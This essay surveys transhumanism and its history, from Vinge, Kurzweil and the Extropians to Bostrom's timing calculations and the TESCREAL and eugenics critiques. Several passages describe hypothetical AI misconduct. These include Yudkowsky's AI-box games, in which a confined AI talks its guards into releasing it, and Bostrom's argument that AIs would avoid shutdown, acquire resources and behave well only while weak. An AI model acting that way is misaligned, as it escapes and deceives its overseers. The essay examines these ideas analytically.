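Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the term "technological singularity" for a period of very rapid change, usually set off by AI that improves itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He listed four routes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from nothing, but so far it has not been.

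Vinge doubted that people could confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a master took one minute to reply, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next message. He also did not think a ban would work, because any country or company that obeyed it would give others the advantage. He considered human extinction possible and thought it might not be the worst outcome.

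Kurzweil, the best-known of these forecasters, extrapolated from the falling price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more likely than not | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike performance on a $10,000 computer in forty years | Two years left |
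| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed 2023, but the wider range is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Open |

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and they do a growing share of AI research. They do not yet meet Good's definition, which requires surpassing people at every intellectual activity. Even so, Vinge's and Kurzweil's predicted dates look much better than the movement's dates for immortality.

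Moravec's record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash programme might produce a humanlike machine in ten years. By 1998 he again estimated forty years, this time for a $1,000 computer. He also expected robots to acquire a lizard's spatial sense first and human reasoning last, but machines now reason far better than they do housework.

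### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991. Its subscribers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, Sandberg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now lets readers search about 256,000 messages from 20 years. The public record begins only in 1996, because early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private. The missing years make it hard to show that any argument appeared on the list first.

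AI was one interest among many. The *Extropians* archive for August 2000, for example, holds 1,633 messages. Its index lists "No nanotech before AI" and "How to build a Mind" alongside messages about gun laws, the safety of tofu and the economy of Somalia.

The subscribers built on Good's and Vinge's ideas mostly by adding detail about how people might control a superintelligence. They discussed "Friendly AI", whose goals would be good for people, "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions, and "Nanny AI", which would protect humanity while it worked out what to do next. All three ideas appeared on the lists years before academics published on them. In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen replied, and the discussion continued on the list. Yudkowsky thought More had underestimated in his comments how different an AI would be from a human, and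 began writing his own account of how to build one.

In 2000 Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, for people who already took the singularity seriously. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale of how startling people find the future. In 2002 he tested Vinge's claim about confinement in games with two subscribers. He played a confined AI, each subscriber played its guard, and he persuaded both to release him using only typed conversation. He never published the transcripts. In three later games for money, he won one and lost two. The games show that some people who felt sure they would not release the AI did so, but they are weak evidence of what a real system could do.

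One famous example may also come from the lists. A "paperclip maximiser" is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and so it turns everything, including people, into them. Yudkowsky mentioned the idea in a March 2003 message, some months before Bostrom presented it in a paper. Yudkowsky believes he described it in an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Sandberg has said he may have thought of the idea himself.

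### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, discovered transhumanism at 11 and the singularity in one of Vinge's books. In "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because it could end death and misery. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to help create superintelligence.

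Yudkowsky later wrote that his view changed in stages. He began to work on friendliness as a precaution, in case there was no objective morality for the machine to discover. *Creating Friendly AI*, his first long treatment of the problem, followed in 2001. Over the next few years he concluded that his original assumption was mistaken. Greater intelligence makes a mind better at reaching its goals, but it does not replace those goals with kinder ones. A chess program, for example, still plays to win as it improves. He also thought humanity might get only one attempt, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent anyone from correcting it.

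At that time, Yudkowsky still hoped that programmers would design an AI whose workings they understood. The industry instead trained large neural networks, whose behaviour their developers cannot fully explain. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Yudkowsky opposes this technology in particular. He still has some hope of making humans more intelligent, because they often start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way.

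### Bostrom's path from enhancement to AI

Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995. In "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) he estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He combined this estimate with the growth of computer power to argue that superintelligence could arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002), which appeared in the World Transhumanist Association's journal, gave the later field its central concept, existential risk. One of the paper's four categories of such risk, "crunches", covers futures in which people survive but can never become posthuman. Someone who sees no great value in becoming posthuman would hardly call that a catastrophe. But a reader doesn't need transhumanist values to see the danger in Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, which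 is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin donated money to Oxford University, and part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI's first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2010 the staff had decided that enhancement would matter less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014).

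In that book Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He adds that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. A system might therefore behave well while it is weak and stop once nobody can control it. Readers can accept this argument without being transhumanists, which partly explains why it spread so widely. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

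### Whose lives count?

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by settling space later, if possible future lives count as much as present ones. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at 10^13. Advanced technology might use each star to run 10^42 computing operations a second, and a human mind might need 10^17:

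10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at any one time.

If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means losing 10^38 lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that software can have a mind, he assumed ten billion biological people around each star, which still gives a loss of about 10^14 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A utilitarian who counts every possible life should therefore accept a very long delay for a slightly safer start. The argument works only if delay reduces the risk, and if failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death.

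Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who count only those now alive have much more reason to want speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this case out. He assumes that people have on average 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when:

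(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on success against ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 per cent.

Waiting may still be better than launching today. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of waiting. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent and a year's research would cut it to 18, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a relative gain of 2.5 per cent, which roughly offsets the deaths during the year. The same rate of progress would make waiting clearly worthwhile if the risk were 50 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent.

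Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work into secret military programmes.

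Whether to delay can depend on whether one counts all future lives or only people alive today. If ten years of delay would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 to 19 per cent, someone who counts all future lives should wait, because the reduction in risk far outweighs the loss of ten years. But about 22 per cent of people alive today would die during the delay, so someone who counts only them should not wait.

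*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* departs less from the caution of 2014 than Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) suggests in calling it a striking evolution, since the two calculations answer different questions. In a preface to the paper, Bostrom says that he left out the analysis based on existential risk and that it would matter to any final judgement. In the online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not call the paper's perspective the correct one.

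In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. But the patient can refuse the operation, whereas a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence without the consent of everyone else, including the young and healthy, who have the most to lose by hurrying.

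### The transhumanists' split over AI

On 9 January 2026 Humanity+ brought four veterans of the Extropians list together online. Max More argued that everyone is dying of ageing and that AI might prevent it, so blocking AI also causes deaths. He said that enforcing a ban might require an authoritarian world government, and he saw no reason why AIs with different training should all turn against people. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he also said that language models had not done anything truly novel, but their results in mathematics have since made that claim out of date.

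Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals can be as dangerous as an AI with one, if none of those goals includes human welfare. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of a country that defied the ban.

Sandberg took a position between them, arguing that nobody could prove a complicated mind safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might together be good enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. He conceded that the layers would eventually fail. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the preferences AIs express, and thought merging with AI was safer than fearing it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer belongs to the pro-AI camp, compared the event to a revival of the old list.

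Yudkowsky told the others that they disagreed about predictions, not values, and Bostrom's threshold supports him. Someone who puts the risk of extinction above 97 per cent should oppose an immediate launch even if they count only people alive today, while someone who puts it at a fraction of 1 per cent may favour a launch after very little delay. Whether future generations count matters most to people who would put the risk at 5 or 20 per cent, because their decision depends on it.

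Goertzel is one of the builders. He helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) he borrowed the name of the Russian Cosmists but dropped Fyodorov's Christian duty to the dead. His central values are joy, growth and choice, and he expects people to merge with machines and spread through space.

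Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, but in 2010 he rejected the Singularity Institute's "scary idea" that an AGI without proven friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. He wrote that nobody had made a rigorous argument for this idea or was likely to produce a proof of friendliness. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, teach them and learn from how they behaved. This approach is sensible as long as early systems resemble later ones and mistakes can still be corrected, but Yudkowsky denies both.

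Hughes, who spent his career defending posthumans, now opposes unrestricted machine minds. He was one of four transhumanists whom the philosopher Nicholas Agar criticised in *Humanity's End* (2010). Agar argued that people's values depend on the kind of beings they are, so they have no reason to want capacities that would make them something else. He also argued that radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, and that even kind ones would leave ordinary people under their rule.

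Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, still rejects Agar's argument when it is applied to enhanced humans. People are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate. A woman with a brain implant for dementia still votes, pays taxes and has a family. A superintelligent machine would share none of this history, and even its makers could not explain it. Hughes therefore uses Agar's argument against AI successionism, the view that AI will replace humanity and that this should be welcomed. Moravec held an early version. Hughes wants "a conservative immigration policy for machines", under which democratic states decide whether to admit them and machines gain legal rights only as they earn trust.

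Agar could answer that many small enhancements might add up to a being just as alien. Hughes would have to reply that gradual change gives society time to respond. That is a good reason to prefer slow change, but it would apply to slow change in AI as well. An uploaded human would also be hard to place in Hughes' scheme, since it would be a machine mind with human relatives.

### Links to the AI companies

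Some links between transhumanists and AI companies are well documented. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met Thiel through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, and his fund became an early investor in DeepMind. Legg had earlier worked for Goertzel, and Hassabis spoke at FHI's first AI conference in 2011. Kurzweil joined Google in 2012.

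*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* and then gave FHI money for technical safety research. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk in 2015, called the book the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough adds that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time at FHI before they helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about the dangers of AGI, had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

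Transhumanists supplied the companies with contacts, money and arguments, but these links do not show that the companies' employees share transhumanist aims. In other cases, the only evidence of influence is resemblance. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI might double the human lifespan and bring people to "escape velocity". The phrase is de Grey's, but by then anyone interested in ageing could have come across it.

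## The main objections: human nature, equality and eugenics

The best-known philosophical critics of transhumanism wrote in the decade after the cloning of Dolly the sheep and worried about drugs, genes and embryos. Most were bioconservatives. Later critics have focused on the movement's links with eugenics and its influence on the AI industry.

### Equal rights and "Factor X"

In 2004 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. His argument, which he had set out in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), runs roughly as follows:

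1. People differ in strength, wealth and intelligence, so their equal rights must rest on something they all share, which Fukuyama calls "Factor X".
2. Factor X is no single ability, such as reason or language. It is the whole set of characteristics that human genes typically produce.
3. Enhancement could change that set in some people and leave others as they are.
4. Enhancement could therefore destroy the basis of equal rights.

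Bostrom replied in 2005 that a society can give full moral status to new kinds of people without taking it from anyone, as societies did when they stopped reserving it for men of one race. Fukuyama's claim about genes is also hard to reconcile with his wish to protect the rights of people with severe disabilities, some of whom lack characteristics typical of the species. If people can lack some of these characteristics and keep their rights, it is hard to see why people with extra ones should lose theirs. John Rawls had offered a better model in 1971, in which equality could depend on reaching a threshold, just as all the points inside a circle are equally inside it. Under this model, improving someone's memory would not change their moral status.

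Fukuyama's political prediction is harder to answer. Enhanced people might decide that the threshold for rights should be higher and that everyone else falls below it. No argument about the true basis of rights can prevent that, and the danger grows if only a minority can afford enhancement.

The objection from inequality starts with Hughes' worry that the rich will buy enhancements and pass the advantage to their children. The biologist Lee Silver imagined a society split into the "GenRich" and the "Naturals", though he still supported the technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), the bioethicist Ronald Green replies that most inventions begin as luxuries and then get cheaper. This reply works better for telephones than for embryo editing, because a person who buys a telephone ten years late gets the same one or a better one, but a child whose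 parents could not afford embryo editing can't get it later. Public provision, which Hughes favours, would shorten the delay if governments were willing to pay.

### Disgust, gifts and designed children

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, argued that disgust can be a moral guide. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance" (1997), his essay against human cloning, he observed that incest and cannibalism horrify people who cannot fully explain why these acts are wrong. He thought this horror expressed a wisdom they could not put into words, and he concluded that people's horror at cloning gave them good reason to think it wrong too.

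Kass admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. His critics think this admission defeats his case. Many white Americans once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage, and in the early 1970s Kass himself opposed in vitro fertilisation, which has since produced more than ten million children. Haldane had predicted in 1923 that this kind of disgust would give way to acceptance. Disgust may be a reason to look for something wrong with a technology, but it does not show that anything is wrong.

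Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that good parents accept a child as a gift. In his view, parents who choose their child's talents are trying to master something they ought to accept, and this damages the relationship even if the procedure is safe and everyone can afford it. Sandel also feared that solidarity would suffer, because successful people owe something to others partly because they did nothing to earn their talents, and they might stop believing this once parents could choose talents in advance.

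The obvious reply is that nature also gives people cancer and dementia. Sandel accepts medicine because it restores normal functioning, but his argument then depends mostly on the idea of what is normal and little on the idea of a gift. Green compares parents to gardeners, who shape a plant as well as protect it, and sees a continuum between music lessons and genetic intervention. Sandel partly agrees, since he finds the same fault in parents who push their children through endless tutoring. His objection is therefore to the parents' attitude. A parent could choose the embryo with the lowest risk of severe depression without having that attitude, and a law against embryo selection would stop this parent as well as the pushy ones.

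The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with the child. His argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) has three premises:

1. To be free and equal, people must be able to see themselves as the authors of their own lives.
2. A child can argue with an upbringing and reject it, but cannot argue with a genetic design.
3. The designer's power over the child can never run the other way.

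Habermas concludes that parents should not design their children. He allows them to prevent serious diseases, because they can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

Defenders reply that nobody consents to their own genes, whether parents or chance determined them, and that some changes give a child more choices. Agar would permit only changes that help a child whatever plan of life they later choose. He therefore allowed parents to make a child hearing but not deaf, and criticised two Deaf women who had looked for a deaf sperm donor.

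This reply works for a better memory or a stronger immune system. It works less well for a child engineered to have a talent for the violin, whose parents expect the child to play. Habermas could also say that the defenders have missed his point, because genes chosen by a parent come with that parent's expectations, unlike genes set by chance. But his argument does not apply to most of transhumanism, such as anti-ageing drugs or brain implants that adults choose for themselves.

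### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many people oppose enhancement merely because they prefer things as they are. In 2006 they proposed a test. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity is asked whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. Those who can't may have status quo bias.

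Suppose a safe treatment would raise everyone's intelligence by the equivalent of ten IQ points, and a critic expects the results to be bad on balance, perhaps because cleverer people would be lonelier or build more destructive weapons. Almost nobody would want to lower everyone's intelligence by ten points instead. A critic who rejects both changes must believe that average human intelligence is already at or near its best possible value, which would be quite a coincidence unless something had put it there.

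A body temperature two degrees higher or lower would be bad for us, and natural selection explains why ours is close to the best value. A critic might explain our level of intelligence the same way, but the explanation is weaker there. Natural selection had to balance intelligence against the disadvantages of a large brain, which makes birth dangerous and needs a lot of food. Caesarean sections and modern farming have reduced both problems. Natural selection also favours traits that leave more descendants, whether or not those traits help people live well.

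The critic can still say that the change itself would be risky or disruptive. To answer this, Bostrom and Ord imagined a poison in the water supply that will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Doctors use a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect exactly. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone adds more poison. If adding poison seems absurd, the critic was objecting neither to higher intelligence nor to a change in intelligence.

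The test is a good one, but it shifts the burden of proof and does not prove anything about any particular drug. It also applies only to people who object to the consequences of enhancement. Sandel and Habermas can agree that more intelligence would be good for everybody and still object to parents choosing it for their children.

### What eugenicists did

Huxley was vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. He became president two years after publishing the essay that made the term "transhumanism" known.

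Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock through controlled breeding. Eugenicists wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people with undesirable traits to have fewer or none. American county fairs held "Fitter Family" contests, at which judges assessed families much as they assessed livestock. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and by 1963 doctors had sterilised roughly 64,000 people under such laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, California had the highest rate, and the victims there included prisoners, patients in mental institutions and women whom officials considered bad mothers. Nazi Germany modelled its 1933 sterilisation law partly on American ones and later committed mass murder.

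Critics argue that transhumanism is wrong because, like eugenics, it aims to improve people by choosing the traits they are born with. Supporters of liberal eugenics, the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits without state coercion, answer that the old eugenics was wrong for other reasons. Its proponents used state power for the supposed good of the population, imposed one idea of a good life, and were badly mistaken about genetics. Supporters say that parents would now choose for the good of their own child, and that different parents would choose differently. Bostrom has argued that the worst crimes of eugenics would not have happened if governments had left these choices to parents.

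The historian Diane Paul and the philosopher Susan Levin reply that coercion never defined eugenics. Paul points out that anyone who equates eugenics with compulsion can call the new technologies harmless by definition. The history of the British movement supports her point. In the 1930s Huxley's own Eugenics Society campaigned to legalise *voluntary* sterilisation, and Britain never passed a law making it compulsory. If voluntary choice were enough to separate transhumanism from eugenics, much of the society's work would not count as eugenic either.

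Levin adds that the promise of free choice may not last. If parents have a moral duty to produce the child with the best chance of the best life, as the bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane hold, there is little room for the variety that liberals promise. Savulescu says the state should not enforce this duty. But in 2008 he and Ingmar Persson wrote that any safe treatments developed to make people more moral should be compulsory, because immoral people with modern weapons could destroy civilisation. The passages on compulsion that Levin quotes come mostly from academic bioethicists, and the Transhumanist Declaration favours personal choice, but the passages do show that an argument for enhancement can easily become an argument for requiring it.

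Paul and Levin seem right that liberal eugenics is a kind of eugenics, and some of its defenders use the word themselves. But that doesn't make it wrong. Forcing a woman to be sterilised violates her rights in a way that offering her a test does not, and this difference matters more than the shared aim.

Voluntary choice is a weaker answer to disabled critics such as Adrienne Asch, who objected to the message that people like her were better not born. No government orders parents to end pregnancies after prenatal tests, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about 80 to 90 per cent end them when tests find certain disorders. Thousands of free decisions can reduce the number of people with a disability and perhaps leave those who remain with less support. A transhumanist can consistently defend the parents' right to choose and also want better services for disabled people,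 but the right to choose does not itself provide those services.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, extended the charge of eugenics to AI. In a paper in the journal *First Monday* (April 2024), they treat seven movements as one bundle, which they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that a singularity is coming and people should prepare for it or bring it about), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Effective altruists use evidence and reason to try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

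Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, and its argument comes down to these steps:

1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely connected to it, so all seven descend from eugenics.
2. The same people belong to several of them.
3. They share a vision in which AGI brings either utopia or extinction.
4. They share the prejudices of the old eugenicists, above all a preoccupation with IQ.
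5. Their ideas and their billionaires' money drive the race to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI continues a eugenic project. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use talk of safety to avoid accountability.

The claim that these movements descend from eugenics is true of Huxley but weaker for the rest. Fyodorov took his cosmism from Christianity, and effective altruists draw far more on Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine than on Galton. In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh responded to earlier versions of the thesis, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and complaining that it ignores each movement's left wing. An idea's origin also doesn't determine whether it is true. Statisticians still use the concept of correlation, which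 Galton developed. But descent from eugenics is a good reason to check whether old prejudices have survived, and Gebru and Torres say they have.

Critics cite as evidence an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was a graduate student. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, that he thought this was true, and that he liked putting it so bluntly. He then used a racial slur to show how others would hear such a remark. He published an apology in January 2023, when he expected the email to become public. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups in test scores. Many readers thought the apology inadequate. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that he also denied supporting eugenics "as the term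 is commonly understood" and then discussed a broader sense that includes genetic screening by prospective parents. Oxford University condemned the language and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

The email is strong evidence that a person at the centre of the movement could write such a thing to its main mailing list in 1996, but weak evidence about the many thousands of people in the seven movements today. To show that the prejudice is pervasive, someone would have to compare these people's attitudes with those of similar people outside the movements, such as other programmers.

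Documented links between transhumanists and the founders of AI companies show that the overlap in people is real. They also share a vision, up to a point. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both believe that human minds are nothing unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares this with Republicans and Democrats both believing in elections. Knowing that they share this belief helps an outsider follow their quarrel, but it would be odd to treat the two parties as one. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of advanced AI, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it kills people. Torres also wants a moratorium, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than either is to Andreessen.

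Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that the real dispute is often about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within thirty years will give it priority over climate change whether or not they consider the interests of future generations.

Gebru and Torres concede that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know about them. Transhumanists helped to start the race to build AGI, but it would be hard to show that they still drive it. A company may want a machine that can do any job simply because employers would pay for one, and governments may want it because their rivals do. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot properly test a system whose uses nobody has defined, so they should build systems for specific tasks. This is one of the paper's best arguments, and whether it is right does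 not depend on whether the history is accurate.

### "Digital eugenics"

Torres has since extended the argument in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), which uses "digital eugenics" for the wish to do away with biology, either by uploading human minds or building AIs to replace us. Unlike the old eugenicists, who wanted one group of humans to dominate the others, digital eugenicists want a new species.

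Some people do hope for this. In June 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a San Francisco mansion, about the future after humankind. The evidence about more famous people is less clear.

Peter Thiel is a poor example of someone who wants AI to replace humanity, and Torres concedes that he does not seem to want this. In a *New York Times* interview in June 2025, Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. News reports and social media made much of the pause, but Thiel answered "Yes" when Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive. He went on to express a fairly traditional kind of transhumanism, saying that he wanted people to be able to transform their hearts, minds and bodies, and that he would rather keep his body than have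 a computer program simulate him.

Elon Musk has been more ambiguous. In 2014 he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. In April 2025, according to Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, he wrote that it increasingly looked as if people were just a bootloader. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI both took him to mean that machines should succeed us.

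They may be right, but the post does not mention people disappearing. It could mean that if humanity turns out to be a bootloader, this would be a good way for things to go. Musk's later interviews fit that reading better. On 20 October, in a conversation that Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) translates into Chinese, he said that people could not expect to control machines a million times cleverer than themselves, and that the machines might treat them like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. On 1 December he repeated that people may be only a bootloader, but said he was still on the human team and that ideally a superintelligence would protect them. Huxiu also reports that he retold his quarrel with Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about humanity. Musk seems to expect people to lose control, which many would consider a disaster, but not to die out.

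In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres grants that most people in the TESCREAL movements want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves, but still calls the movements as a whole "pro-extinctionist". The word covers two very different futures. *Homo sapiens* would come to an end if everyone freely chose to become posthuman over several centuries, with nobody killed, or if machines killed everyone next year. Yudkowsky might accept the gradual future and has spent two decades trying to prevent the violent one, so a label that fits him and Faggella equally well is not much use for predicting what either will do.

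Torres makes a stronger case about consent. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that people could either be a bootloader and fade away or work out how to merge with machines. In May 2026, though, he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) asks who would be allowed to merge, and doubts that billionaires would invite everybody else. Torres also believes that nearly everyone would reject rule by superintelligent machines. The essay on war cites no survey for this, but it is probably true of most people. Transhumanists usually answer worries about enhancement by saying that nobody has to have it. They can say this about a drug or a brain implant, but a person who declined to merge would still have to live in a world run by the machines.
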